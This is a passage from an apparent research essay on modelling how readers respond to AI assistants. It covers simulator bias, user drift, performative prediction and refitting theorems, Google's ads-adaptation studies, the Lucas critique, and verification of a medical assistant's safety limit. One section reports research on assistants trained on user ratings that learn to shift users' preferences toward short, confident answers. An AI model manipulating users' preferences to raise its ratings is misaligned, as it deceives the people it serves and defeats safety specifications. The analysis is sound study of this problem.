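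Post-trained models tend to give less varied answers than people do, but this can't fully explain why they match people worse than base models do. Less variety alone wouldn't change how often a model's single most likely answer matches people's choices, and the post-trained models' matched less often. Binz and colleagues suggest that training toward correct answers overwrites the biases and shortcuts of human reasoning. This would be a serious problem for a model of misled readers, because its main task is to predict people's mistakes.

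The gap widened while the base models were improving, so each new assistant didn't necessarily simulate people worse than the one before. Some of that improvement might come from memorization, since newer models may have seen more of the published experiments. The Stanford agents also seem to have matched people somewhat better after switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5. Pohl and colleagues found no general trend in accuracy across successive stages of post-training in the OLMo 3 family. Their test covered opinions on three topics, while Psych-201 covers hundreds of experiments, so the effect of post-training may depend on the task.

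A new model can therefore improve a simulator or make it worse. Its later cutoff adds recent text, but not necessarily recent measurements of how readers respond. The operator would have to validate the updated simulator as a new reader model. Training directly on human responses can help, although those responses also come from a particular period. Centaur, which was trained this way, predicted people's responses better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen.

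### Simulated readers who change with the text

A simulation can also make readers appear to respond differently when it has only changed who the readers are. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, a researcher tests two health-coaching chatbots on a simulated 30-year-old man, and one of the chatbots discusses exercise in technical terms. The language model fills in whatever the description leaves out, so it may reply to this coach as a serious athlete would and to the other as a less active man would. The researcher then attributes the difference in replies to the coaching, when it came from simulating two different men.

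In a randomized experiment with real people, the choice of coach can't affect who the participants are. Let L be the short description, X the traits it leaves out, and a the version of the text that someone reads. The average response to version a is then

Σ P(X | L) · (average response of people with traits X to version a),

where the sum runs over all possible traits. In the simulation, P(X | L) becomes P(X | a, L), because the traits now depend on the text.

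This could make an unsafe medical assistant appear to meet its 2% limit. Suppose an answer misleads 1% of nurses and 3% of everyone else, whether its wording is plain or technical. The language model is told only that the reader is a forty-year-old woman. If it simulates a nurse 10% of the time with the plain wording and 60% of the time with the technical wording, the simulated rate of misled readers is 2.8% for the plain wording and 1.8% for the technical wording. The technical wording appears to meet the limit, although it misleads real readers as often as the plain wording does.

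Lin and colleagues tested for user drift by asking simulated people control questions about things that what they read couldn't have changed, such as their race or citizenship. In one experiment, the simulated people read a leading statement before answering a political survey question. In two others, they talked to a chatbot that either praised or criticized a book or film. Across the models and experiments, answers to the control questions often differed substantially between conditions. Two of the smaller models showed little difference in the film experiment, but one of them, Gemma 3 4B, showed a particularly large difference in the survey experiment.

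The researchers tried to reduce user drift by adding more traits to each description and keeping them the same in both conditions. Adding income, education and other general details sometimes made the drift worse at first. Adding religion and traits closely related to the topic usually reduced it, though one model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly improved in the chatbot experiments. The estimated effects of the texts also changed with the first added traits and then levelled off, which suggests that user drift had distorted the original estimates. The later estimates could still be wrong about real people, because the method only makes the simulated groups more alike.

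For the medical assistant, the operator could specify each simulated reader's profession. But traits left out of the description, such as experience with a particular drug, could still vary with the wording. Showing each wording to a randomly chosen group of real readers would reveal the error, because both groups would contain about the same share of nurses.

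## Performative prediction: refitting a model that changes the people it describes

Using an accurate model of readers can change how they read, and this performative shift can make the model inaccurate. Suppose the model predicts that patients will misread long answers about blood thinners, so the operator has the assistant keep those answers short. Patients get used to short answers and begin to skim the few long ones. If the operator refits the model and deploys it again, the patients' reading habits may change again.

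Research on performative prediction gives conditions under which this loop of repeated refitting converges, and estimates of how many refits that takes. But a model that has converged isn't necessarily accurate, and an accurate model may describe an assistant that breaks its safety specification.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has heard it.

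For example, the operator of the medical assistant might publish the percentage of readers it expects to mislead. A lower figure reassures people, who then check fewer answers. With invented numbers,

actual percentage = 2.4 − 0.5 · (published percentage).

Publishing 1.4% leads to 1.7%, and publishing 1.7% leads to 1.55%. Publishing 1.6% leads to exactly 1.6%, so that forecast comes true. (Economists know a related problem as the Lucas critique.)

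A reader model makes a separate prediction for each pair of reader and answer. No model of a manageable size will get all of them right, so an operator has to decide which errors to accept.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, extended the idea from a single forecast to a predictive model. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts. After the operator deploys the model θ, the population settles into a distribution D(θ). For a reader model, D(θ) describes which readers turn up, what they read and how they respond. The distribution map is the rule that links each possible model to its population.

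A loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on one observation Z, for instance the squared difference between the predicted and actual response. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the population that it gives rise to:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

The model θ appears twice in this formula because it makes the predictions and also influences the people who respond. That allows two definitions of a good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on D(θ), the population that results from its use, so an operator who refits it on fresh data gets the same model back.

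An operator can easily check whether a model is stable by collecting new data, refitting and seeing whether the model changes. Checking whether it is optimal would require knowing how readers would have responded to every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the operator never sees data that would justify switching, even if a better model exists.

### A reader who accepts or rejects a claim

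Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe readers who accept or reject a claim. Let x be 1 for trusting readers and −1 for skeptical ones. The model predicts that a reader accepts the claim with probability ½ + θx, while the true probability is

½ + μx + εθx.

Here μ is the readers' own lean, and ε is the share of the predicted lean that they add to it, perhaps because the assistant tells them how similar readers responded.

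With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, each refit sets θ to the lean readers currently show, which is 0.2 plus a fifth of the old θ. The table shows this for the trusting readers, starting from a model that predicts no lean.

| Model | θ | Predicted acceptance | Actual acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| First refit | 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| Second refit | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| Third refit | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
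| Stable model | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| Optimal model | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% |

Each refit cuts the error to a fifth of its previous size. If the operator allowed an error of up to 0.6 percentage points for each kind of reader, the third refit would be the first to meet that limit.

Readers who grow wary move away from the prediction, which makes ε negative. With ε = −0.2, θ goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.16, then 0.168, and settles near 0.167. The predictions now alternate between too high and too low, but the errors shrink just as fast.

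The optimal model in the table overstates acceptance by almost 7 points, while the stable model is exactly right. The optimal model still has a lower average squared error, 0.1833 compared with 0.1875, because squared error also depends on how much readers disagree. A strong prediction pushes trusting readers toward accepting the claim and skeptical readers toward rejecting it, which makes individual responses easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning about people as they are. An operator who needs accurate percentages for a proof should prefer the stable model here, and should be suspicious of any reader model that becomes more accurate by making its readers more uniform.

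### When refitting converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues concerns repeated refitting, in which the operator deploys a model, waits for the population to respond, then fits and deploys the best model for the new population. Whether this process converges depends on three numbers.

The first, ε, limits how strongly the population reacts to a change of model. For any two models θ and θ′,

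distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε · (distance between θ and θ′).

The distance between the two populations is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a heap of sand, this would be the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one heap into the other. The second number, γ, is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward as the model moves away from the best one. A large γ means that one model fits the data clearly better than the others. The third, β, is an upper bound on how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes by one unit.

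If ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and refitting converges to it from any starting point.

The proof compares the populations that result from deploying two different models, θ and θ′. These populations differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. For any given model, the slope of the average loss therefore differs between the populations by at most βε times that distance. At the best model for the second population, the slope for that population is zero, so the slope for the first population is at most βε times the distance between θ and θ′. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, a slope of size s means the lowest point is no more than s/γ away. The two refitted models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original two.

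If that ratio is below 1, every refit brings the models closer together. Taking the stable model as one of the two, its distance from the other after k refits is at most

(εβ/γ)^k · (starting distance).

In the example of trusting and skeptical readers, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.2, the same factor by which the errors shrank.

Perdomo and colleagues also express the theorem as a number of refits. When the ratio is 0.5, their formula gives 2 · ln(100), or 10 refits after rounding up, to reduce the distance a hundredfold. At one refit a quarter, this takes two and a half years. The power formula above, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use, is tighter and gives the following limits.

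| εβ/γ | Refits for a hundredfold reduction | Time at one refit a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 7 | 21 months |
| 0.9 | 44 | 11 years |

These times are only right if readers finish responding to each model within the quarter. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory leaves this response time unspecified. Drivers may settle into new routes within hours of a change to their navigation apps, while loan applicants may take years to work out how a bank's new model treats them. If readers needed a year to adjust to each new model, seven refits would take seven years.

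Nobody knows the ratio for readers of AI-written text. Perdomo and colleagues tested refitting on financial data from 18,357 people, but they simulated how loan applicants would alter their finances in response to a bank's model, using a response rule they chose themselves. Refitting converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and failed to converge for large ones. The theorem's condition held only at ε = 0.01, but refitting also converged at some larger values, so the condition can be stricter than necessary. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map.

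It is also unclear how to apply the theorem to a large simulator. The theorem defines the distance between models by their parameters, but readers only see an assistant's outputs, and two language models with very different parameters may lead to the same answers. The loss of a large neural network also lacks the single, sharply curved minimum that the proof requires. The theorem suits a short written rule with a few adjustable numbers much better than it suits Centaur. Binz and colleagues refined one such rule with Centaur's help.

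### A warning that makes refitting alternate

Refitting can also fail to converge. Suppose the medical assistant adds a warning to an answer whenever its reader model predicts that the answer will mislead at least half of readers. Suppose also that the answer misleads every reader without the warning and none with it. If the model predicts 100%, the assistant adds the warning, and 0% of readers in the new data are misled. The refitted model then predicts 0%, so the assistant drops the warning, and 100% of readers in the next data are misled.

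Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematics to show that a stable model may not exist. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because a tiny change in the prediction near one half completely changes the outcome, which no value of ε allows. The optimal prediction is one half, which is always wrong by exactly 50 points.

Such jumps are common where institutions act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

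The operator of the medical assistant can solve this simply by treating the warning as part of the text. A reader model that makes separate predictions for the answer with and without the warning would be right in both cases. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss the same solution for a bank whose high interest rates make borrowers more likely to default, which is to predict the risk of default at each rate. But they consider it harder to deal with customers who change their behavior because they know about the model.

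A reader model has to include what people have seen before. Otherwise, it can't account for those who have seen warnings for months and now treat every answer without one as safe.

### Readers with a memory

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the same model always leads to the same population. But readers can change even when the model doesn't. For example, the woman who stopped phoning her pharmacist was using the same assistant throughout.

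Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added memory to the theory. In their version, the population after each round depends on the current model and on the population in the round before:

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t),

where d_t is the population in round t and Tr is the transition rule. The goal is now a stable pair, consisting of a population that no longer changes while the model stays in use, and a model that has the lowest loss on that population.

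In this version ε limits the reaction to both inputs. If two populations or two models differ, the populations that follow can differ by at most ε times the sum of those differences. Refitting converges if

ε · (1 + β/γ) < 1.

When β equals γ, the original theorem allows any ε below 1, but this one requires ε to be below ½. Brown and colleagues give an example in which refitting fails for ε between ½ and 1. Suppose an operator always predicts that readers' trust will equal the last value observed, and their actual trust in each round is 1 + ε · (previous trust) + ε · (predicted trust). With ε = 0.6 and a starting value of 1, trust rises to 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4, and keeps growing. Without the previous-trust term, it would settle at 2.5.

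Memory can also slow convergence down without preventing it. Brown and colleagues describe populations that move part of the way toward their eventual response in each round. Take the trusting readers again, with μ and ε still at 0.2, and let them move a tenth of the way each month. With monthly refits, the model needs 56 months to come a hundred times closer to the stable one. It would need three if readers responded fully within each month. (These readers don't satisfy the condition above, because they carry over 90% of their lean from month to month. Like the original condition, it guarantees convergence but isn't always necessary.)

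Readers also respond at different speeds. People who use the assistant daily may already have adapted to this month's version while occasional users are still reacting to last winter's. Brown and colleagues used the same loan data to simulate three groups that respond at different speeds, and compared a bank that refitted every round with one that waited until every group had caught up. Waiting required fewer refits at two of the three strengths of response they tried, but more rounds overall. Fewer refits might be worth the delay for an operator who needs a new proof after each one. Except at the strongest response, the predictions became accurate long before the model stopped changing.

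But Brown and colleagues write that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition rule exists, let alone to determine how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements that refitting is a sensible policy if people don't react too strongly to the model or to their own history.

### Stability under any history

Farina and Perdomo removed the assumptions about how people respond, so the population in each round can depend in any way on every model deployed so far. Their theorem instead requires the operator to choose models with a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever the data are.

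For a loss with a clear minimum, one such algorithm refits the model on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest round. The excess average loss after T rounds is at most a constant times (ln T + 1)/T. With quarterly refits, this bound is about a fifth as large after ten years as after one.

This method stops the endless alternation in the warning example. The first prediction is 100% and the second is 0%, as before. The third is the average of the two outcomes so far, or 50%. The next are 33%, 50%, 40% and 50%, and the sequence converges to 50%.

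This result is weaker than it sounds for an operator who has promised to mislead fewer than 2% of readers. It concerns the average loss over all rounds, so a reader model could be badly wrong for several months if this were offset by lower losses later. It also compares the operator's models with a single fixed model on the readers who actually appeared. Had the operator used that fixed model all along, readers would have had different experiences and might have responded differently. The algorithms that Farina and Perdomo discuss also need convex losses, which large neural networks don't have.

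### Stable models that are wrong and accurate models that are unstable

In the warning example, the operator who refits on all the data ends up predicting that the answer will mislead about half of readers, but in every round the answer misleads either all of them or none. By Farina and Perdomo's definition, the sequence of models is stable because no other fixed prediction would have done better, yet every prediction is wrong by about 50 percentage points. They also cite examples from earlier work in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

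A stable model can also be accurate while the assistant it describes is unsafe. If the claim in the earlier example is false, the stable model correctly predicts that 75% of trusting readers will believe it. If the first number in the formula for published percentages were 3.3 instead of 2.4, the forecast that comes true would be 2.2%. The operator could publish that figure honestly and never need to correct it, but it would exceed the 2% limit. The verifier would at least detect this, because the reader model is right.

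The opposite case may be more useful in practice. The trusting readers who move a tenth of the way each month take years to reach a stable state. But an operator who refits every month is never wrong about their acceptance by more than 0.4 percentage points, because readers change so little between refits. An operator who keeps the first fitted model is wrong by almost 0.8 points in the second month, and the error grows toward 4 points. The operator can keep a guarantee valid while readers are still changing, as long as they change little between checks.

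Every refit still requires a new proof, because it replaces the predictions m(r) that the verifier's bound depends on. Refitting until the model stops changing could therefore require seven proofs in under two years, and each would describe readers as they were before the latest model went into use.

If the original theorem's conditions held, the operator could avoid some of this work. With εβ/γ at 0.5, each refit changes the model by at most half as much as the one before, so all future refits together can move it no further than the latest one did. The verifier could then check every model within that distance of the current one, and the result would cover all future refits. This requires a trustworthy upper limit on ε and a reader model simple enough for the verifier to check a whole range of versions.

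### Refitting on the responses an operator can observe

The theorems above also assume that the operator can observe the whole population or a fair sample of it, but some readers never report what they did after reading an answer. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a lender that learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. They prove that refitting on those cases alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. This can happen even if the population doesn't react to the model.

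Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about the missing cases, within limits that the lender has other reasons to believe. For the medical assistant, suppose 60% of readers answer a follow-up survey, and the assistant misled 1% of them. If we know nothing about the rest, the overall share misled could be anything from 0.6% to 40.6%. If we know from pharmacy records that the assistant misled at most 3% of the others, the overall share is at most 1.8%, and the guarantee still holds. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that refitting with such worst-case assumptions stays within a limited distance of the stable model, and that this distance shrinks as the limits tighten.

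Even complete data on current users may be misleading about future ones. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider predictions that affect both an app's existing users and the wider population. In the worst case, existing users behave as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite. For example, regular users might come to trust an assistant that treats them as trusting, while its reputation for flattering people makes newcomers suspicious. Checking the model against regular users would then confirm it even as it became wrong about the wider population. To avoid this, the operator would have to recruit some people who had never used the assistant for each revalidation.

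### Competing assistants and outside causes

Most people who read one assistant's answers also use others, and every company's updates can change how these readers respond. Farina and Perdomo describe a result by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues for several companies that refit at the same time. Refitting converges if the squares of the companies' εβ/γ ratios add up to less than 1. If each ratio is 0.5, the total is 0.75 for three companies but 1.0 for four, so four companies don't meet the condition even though each would converge on its own.

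Farina and Perdomo's own theorem has no such limit on the number of companies or the strength of their influence. But it requires all of them to use no-regret algorithms, and the operator of a medical assistant can't control how its competitors update their chatbots.

Some causes of drift have nothing to do with any company's reader model, such as a news story about a dangerous answer or a school course on checking sources. Jaewook Lee and Tijana Zrnic's *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the population as a mixture:

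population in round t = (1 − α_t) · D(θ_t) + α_t · P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't influence and α_t is its share. For a small medical assistant whose users mostly talk to ChatGPT, α_t would be close to 1, and the theory of performative prediction would matter little. For an assistant that a national health service offers to everyone, it could matter a great deal.

The two kinds of drift can reinforce each other. Suppose experience with other chatbots increases the trusting readers' own lean, μ, by 1 percentage point a quarter. If these readers ignored the model's predictions, a model refitted every quarter would always be 1 point behind. With ε = 0.2, they also respond to the rising predictions, and the lag grows to 1.25 points. With ε = −0.2, it shrinks to about 0.83 points. In all three cases, refitting never reaches a stable model, because the stable model keeps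 moving. Older machine-learning research on concept drift allows for any cause of change.

An operator could also measure its own influence on users by releasing an update to a random half of them first, as Anthropic could do with Claude. It could then show both halves the same test answers and divide the difference in their responses by the size of the update to get a rough estimate of ε. The estimate would be too low if users of the old version heard about the new one from friends and adjusted their habits too, or if the trial ended before people finished adapting.

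## Search-ad clicks at Google and other attempts to model adaptation

The theory of performative prediction shows what follows if people respond to a model with a given strength and speed, but someone has to measure both. Google has done so for one narrow habit, clicking on the ads next to its search results. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how people become less willing to click on ads in general after seeing poor ones (ads blindness) and more willing after seeing good ones (ads sightedness). A good ad, in this paper, is relevant to the search and leads to a good page.

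This is response drift, because the same kind of person responds differently to the same ad. It is also a performative shift, because Google's own choice of ads causes it.

### Separating learning from the immediate effect

Suppose Google wants to know what would happen if it showed more ads. In an ordinary experiment it would show the current page, A, to one random group and the page with more ads, B, to another. Write m(page, history) for the click rate of people with a given history who see a given page. After three months, the difference between the groups is

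m(B, B) − m(A, A) = [m(B, A) − m(A, A)] + [m(B, B) − m(B, A)].

The first bracket is the immediate effect of showing B to people who are used to A. The second is what people have learned from months of B. A companion post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), explains that the learned part is often much smaller. The immediate effect also shifts with the seasons and with other updates to Google's systems, and even a small shift can hide the learning. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

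Their first solution was to show both groups the same page after the treatment ended. Any remaining difference in clicks must then come from the groups' histories. But this gives no result until the treatment is over, which can take months, and the difference may start to fade as soon as everyone sees the same page.

The second solution takes a measurement every day. Google mostly tells users apart by cookies, small files stored in their browsers. It shows page B to one fixed group of cookies throughout the experiment. Every day, it also draws a new random group from a large pool that normally gets page A, and shows that group page B for one day only. Both groups see the same page on the same date and differ only in what they saw before, so comparing them isolates the second bracket. If 10.0% of the new group clicked and 9.4% of the fixed group did (invented figures), months of page B would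 have reduced clicking by 6%.

All of this depends on random exposure. Chance decided who saw more ads for three months, so the two groups had no other systematic differences. Heavy and light chatbot users, by contrast, differ in many ways besides usage. Measuring both groups on the same day also avoids a problem in Claude's usage logs, where nobody can fully separate the effect of experience from the effects of the date and the kind of person who joined.

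Cookies track people imperfectly. Someone who clears their cookies or switches to another device may leave the long-exposed group without Google noticing, which would tend to make the measured learning too small. Hohnhold and colleagues think it is unlikely that the results came from something unusual about long-lived cookies, because larger changes in the treatment had larger effects and ad quality predicted the results, which unusual cookies would not explain.

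### The shape and speed of learning

The researchers plotted ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level and flattened out, roughly along an exponential curve:

change after t days = (eventual change) · (1 − e^(−t/τ)).

The time constant τ is the time it takes for about 63% of the change to happen. One value of τ fitted all ten curves reasonably well. The post doesn't give that value in days, but it says the studies usually lasted about three months. The table shows how much of the change would be complete for three possible values of τ.

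| τ | After 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| 90 days | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| 1 year | 8% | 22% | 63% |

If the time constant were a year, a three-month curve would look almost straight. The curves visibly flattened, so the time constant is more likely to be weeks or a few months.

A shared time constant makes early forecasts possible. If clicking has fallen by 2% after 30 days and τ is 30 days, the eventual fall will be 3.2%. If τ is 90 days, it will be 7.1%. An accurate forecast therefore needs an accurate estimate of τ, and getting that estimate requires running at least a few studies nearly to the end.

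There is little reason to expect readers of medical answers to adapt at the same speed. People learn within seconds whether an ad was worth clicking, but they may not discover that an answer about a drug was wrong until weeks later, if ever. However, people's sense of closeness to a chatbot rose measurably within five days. The shape of the curve may also differ, because each of Google's curves shows the response to one lasting change, while chatbot users face a new change every few months. Two exponential curves that start at different times and move in opposite directions can add up to a rise and then a fall, as happened with "delve."

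Experiments at other companies give more reasons for caution. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a redesigned button at Microsoft that people clicked less each day as the novelty wore off. Other features gain users over time as people get used to them. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues estimate this learning from how the gap between two groups changes during an experiment. Their method is simpler than Google's but relies more on the immediate effect staying constant. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) found that more and less active members adapted differently to the number of ads in their feed. Google's curves average over everyone in a group, so they would hide such differences.

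### What Google changed

Google couldn't run a three-month study for every decision, so the researchers built models that predicted long-term learning from short-term measures of ad quality. Each completed study supplied only one data point, and several studies tested similar changes. A complicated model could easily have fitted so little data by accident, so the researchers preferred simple models that people could interpret. These predicted reactions to a fairly wide range of changes to the ads, but changes to the look of the page were much harder to understand.

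In 2011, Google changed the formula that ranks ads to account for how showing an ad affects people's later behavior, which gave more weight to whether they were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. A short experiment might have favored more ads, because the extra clicks come immediately, before people learn to ignore the ads.

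### An equivalent for assistant users

Large companies can keep experimental groups of users separate for a long time. For its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), Google removed news results for 1% of users in eight European countries and kept the groups fixed through day 78 to see what people learned. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis uses a nine-year experiment at Facebook, which was possible because the company had kept a group of users out of its other tests.

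The operator of the medical assistant could copy Google's daily comparison by keeping a random group on the old version for several months, giving everyone else the new one, and each day showing the new version to a few people drawn from the old group. These people and the regular users of the new version would then see identical test answers. If the assistant personalizes its answers, the operator would have to turn that off during the test so that both groups read the same text.

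Measuring the outcome would be harder than it was for Google, which records clicks automatically. No log records whether a reader believed an answer, so the operator would have to ask, and the question might prompt the reader to check. Some of the test answers would also have to be wrong, since the aim is to learn how often people accept errors. The operator would need to correct those errors immediately, and readers would learn from each correction that the assistant makes mistakes, so each person could take the test only once or twice. By the usual statistical standards, the operator would need about 7,300 people in each group to tell a rate of 1.4% of readers misled from a rate of 2%.

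Even then, the comparison would miss drift that affects both groups equally, because Google's design measures what a company's own changes do to its users. If a news story about a dangerous answer made all readers more wary, the difference between the groups would remain zero. The operator would also have to track the actual percentage of readers misled, since that is what the guarantee covers.

### Fitted rules and what lies beneath them

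Google could predict adaptation because its researchers had identified a cause, people's experience of ad quality. The economist Robert Lucas made a general argument for modeling such causes in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time predicted the effects of new policies using models that contained fitted rules, such as a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Lucas argued that these rules describe how people act under the existing policy, and that they no longer hold when a new policy changes people's best course of action. In his view, economists should instead model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and derive behavior from that.

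A reader model can be wrong in the same way. Suppose 4% of the assistant's answers are wrong, 40% of readers check their answer with a pharmacist, and checking always catches the error. The assistant then misleads 0.04 × 0.6 = 2.4% of readers. If the operator halves the error rate to 2%, a model fitted with a 40% checking rate would predict that the assistant misleads 1.2% of readers.

But suppose readers check only when it is worth their while. A wrong answer costs a reader 100 minutes of trouble, and checking costs between 0 and 10 minutes, spread evenly across readers. A reader checks if

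(chance of an error) · 100 minutes > (that reader's cost of checking).

When 4% of answers are wrong, checking saves 4 minutes on average, so the 40% of readers who can check in less time than that will do so. When 2% are wrong, only 20% check, and the assistant misleads 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% of readers. Checking takes each reader as long as before, but the cutoff in their rule for when to check has fallen from 4 minutes to 2. An assistant that is wrong 8% of the time would also mislead 1.6%, because 80% of its readers would check.

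The calculation assumes that readers know the error rate. If it rose from 2% to 8% without anyone noticing, 20% would still check, and the assistant would mislead 6.4% of readers until they learned of the change. So even a model built on causes expected to last needs something like Google's learning curve. Those causes may also change. Checking would take less effort, for instance, if pharmacies began answering questions online.

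*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* adapts two existing models of the American economy instead of replacing them. It simulates different rates of money growth while letting people's expectations respond to each policy. An operator might similarly keep a language-model simulator but recalculate its readers' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy after each update.

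Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showing that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended is open to the same criticism. People who form expectations about everything relevant to them will also form expectations about future policy, so a change in policy may not surprise them. Grossman proposes modeling the policymaker's choices as well. For the medical assistant, the world model would then have to describe the operator, because readers who expect the company to tighten its answers after every scandal may relax before it has done anything.

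### The Gergen–Schlenker dispute

Psychologists had already argued about whether anything beneath behavior stays fixed. In *Social Psychology as History* (1973), Kenneth Gergen claimed that findings about social behavior hold only for a time because people can learn about them. Someone who reads that bystanders in a crowd tend not to help may decide to help, and people who dislike being predictable may do the opposite of what a theory predicts. Values and customs also change for other reasons. Gergen allowed that some findings last longer, especially those tied closely to human biology.

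Barry Schlenker replied in *Social Psychology and Science* (1974) that changes in behavior don't show that the underlying processes have changed. Scientific laws are conditional, so the same law predicts a different result under new conditions. A theory can treat people's knowledge of a finding as one of those conditions.

Gergen and Schlenker could each explain why some scientists seem to have stopped writing "delve" once it became known as a sign of ChatGPT. Gergen could say that publishing the pattern helped to end it. Schlenker could reply that the scientists cared about their reputations throughout, and that only their information had changed.

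If Gergen is right, any fitted model of readers will go out of date, and publishing it may make that happen sooner. That is a problem for guaranteed-safe AI, whose supporters want outsiders to be able to audit the world model. If Schlenker is right, the operator should include in the model what readers know, such as whether they can recognize AI-written text, and a model with the right conditions could last much longer.

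The dispute is hard to settle in general, because after any failed prediction someone can propose a deeper process that didn't change. It is easier to settle on a particular task, where the operator could fit one model that includes readers' knowledge and one that doesn't, then test both on readers from a later year. But even if Schlenker is right, a list of lasting processes isn't enough to predict a percentage to within 0.6 points, and the operator would still have to measure what readers currently know.

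### Assistants that influence what users want

An assistant trained to please its users may also learn to change them. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard mathematical model of decisions over time, an AI system takes an action a in a situation s and receives a fixed reward R(s, a). Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's current preferences, v, and let the action affect what those preferences become:

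reward = R_v(s, a), with new situation and preferences drawn from P(s′, v′ | s, v, a).

For example, suppose a reader initially rates answers with sources at 6 and short, confident answers at 4. After one short answer, the reader gets used to the style and rates short answers at 10 and sourced ones at 3. Over two questions, two sourced answers earn 12 points and two short ones earn 4 + 10 = 14, so training on users' ratings favors the short answers. The two short answers are worth only 8 points by the reader's original preferences, but 20 by the new ones.

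Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the AI system should aim for in such cases. They find that each either permits influence that people would not want or makes the system too cautious. The comparison doesn't settle whose judgment should count when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. The model also takes as given how likely preferences are to change, so an operator can't use it to estimate how quickly real readers adapt.

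The medical assistant's specification avoids some of this difficulty because it uses medical guidelines to define a misled reader, and those don't depend on what the reader likes. If the specification were based on satisfaction, the assistant could meet it by changing what satisfies people.

### Proofs that cover a set of behaviors

An operator who can't predict how readers will adapt could use a proof that covers a set of possible reader behaviors. Such a proof would stay valid longer, but fewer answers would pass.

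Suppose 30% of readers currently don't check the assistant's answers, and the operator has good evidence that this share rises by at most 2 percentage points a month. The assistant can state a specific dose, which misleads 4% of readers who don't check and 0.5% of those who do. General advice misleads 2.5% and 0.5%. Referring everyone to a pharmacist misleads nobody. If u is the share who don't check, the share misled by a specific dose is

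u · 4% + (1 − u) · 0.5%.

The table shows the worst case for each kind of answer as the set grows.

| Share not checking | How long the set is wide enough | Specific dose | General advice | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Today only | 1.55% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Up to 40% | 5 months | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Up to 60% | 15 months | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Up to 100% | No limit | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0% |

With a limit of 2%, a proof for five months allows specific doses, while a proof for fifteen months allows only general advice. A proof that covers every possible share of readers who check stays valid when that share changes. But it allows the assistant only to refer people to a pharmacist, without answering any of their questions.

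The example varies only one quantity. If readers who don't check could also become easier to mislead, the 4% could rise too, and the specific dose would fail sooner. But the operator could use a model of why people check to rule out some combinations. Readers who know that an assistant is often wrong are unlikely to stop checking it, so the proof may not need to cover that case for long.

An operator who uses a set of possible behaviors doesn't have to predict exactly what readers will do, but does need an upper limit on how fast they can change. Only repeated measurement could support a limit such as 2 points a month.

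### Dickson's objection and Ammann's reply

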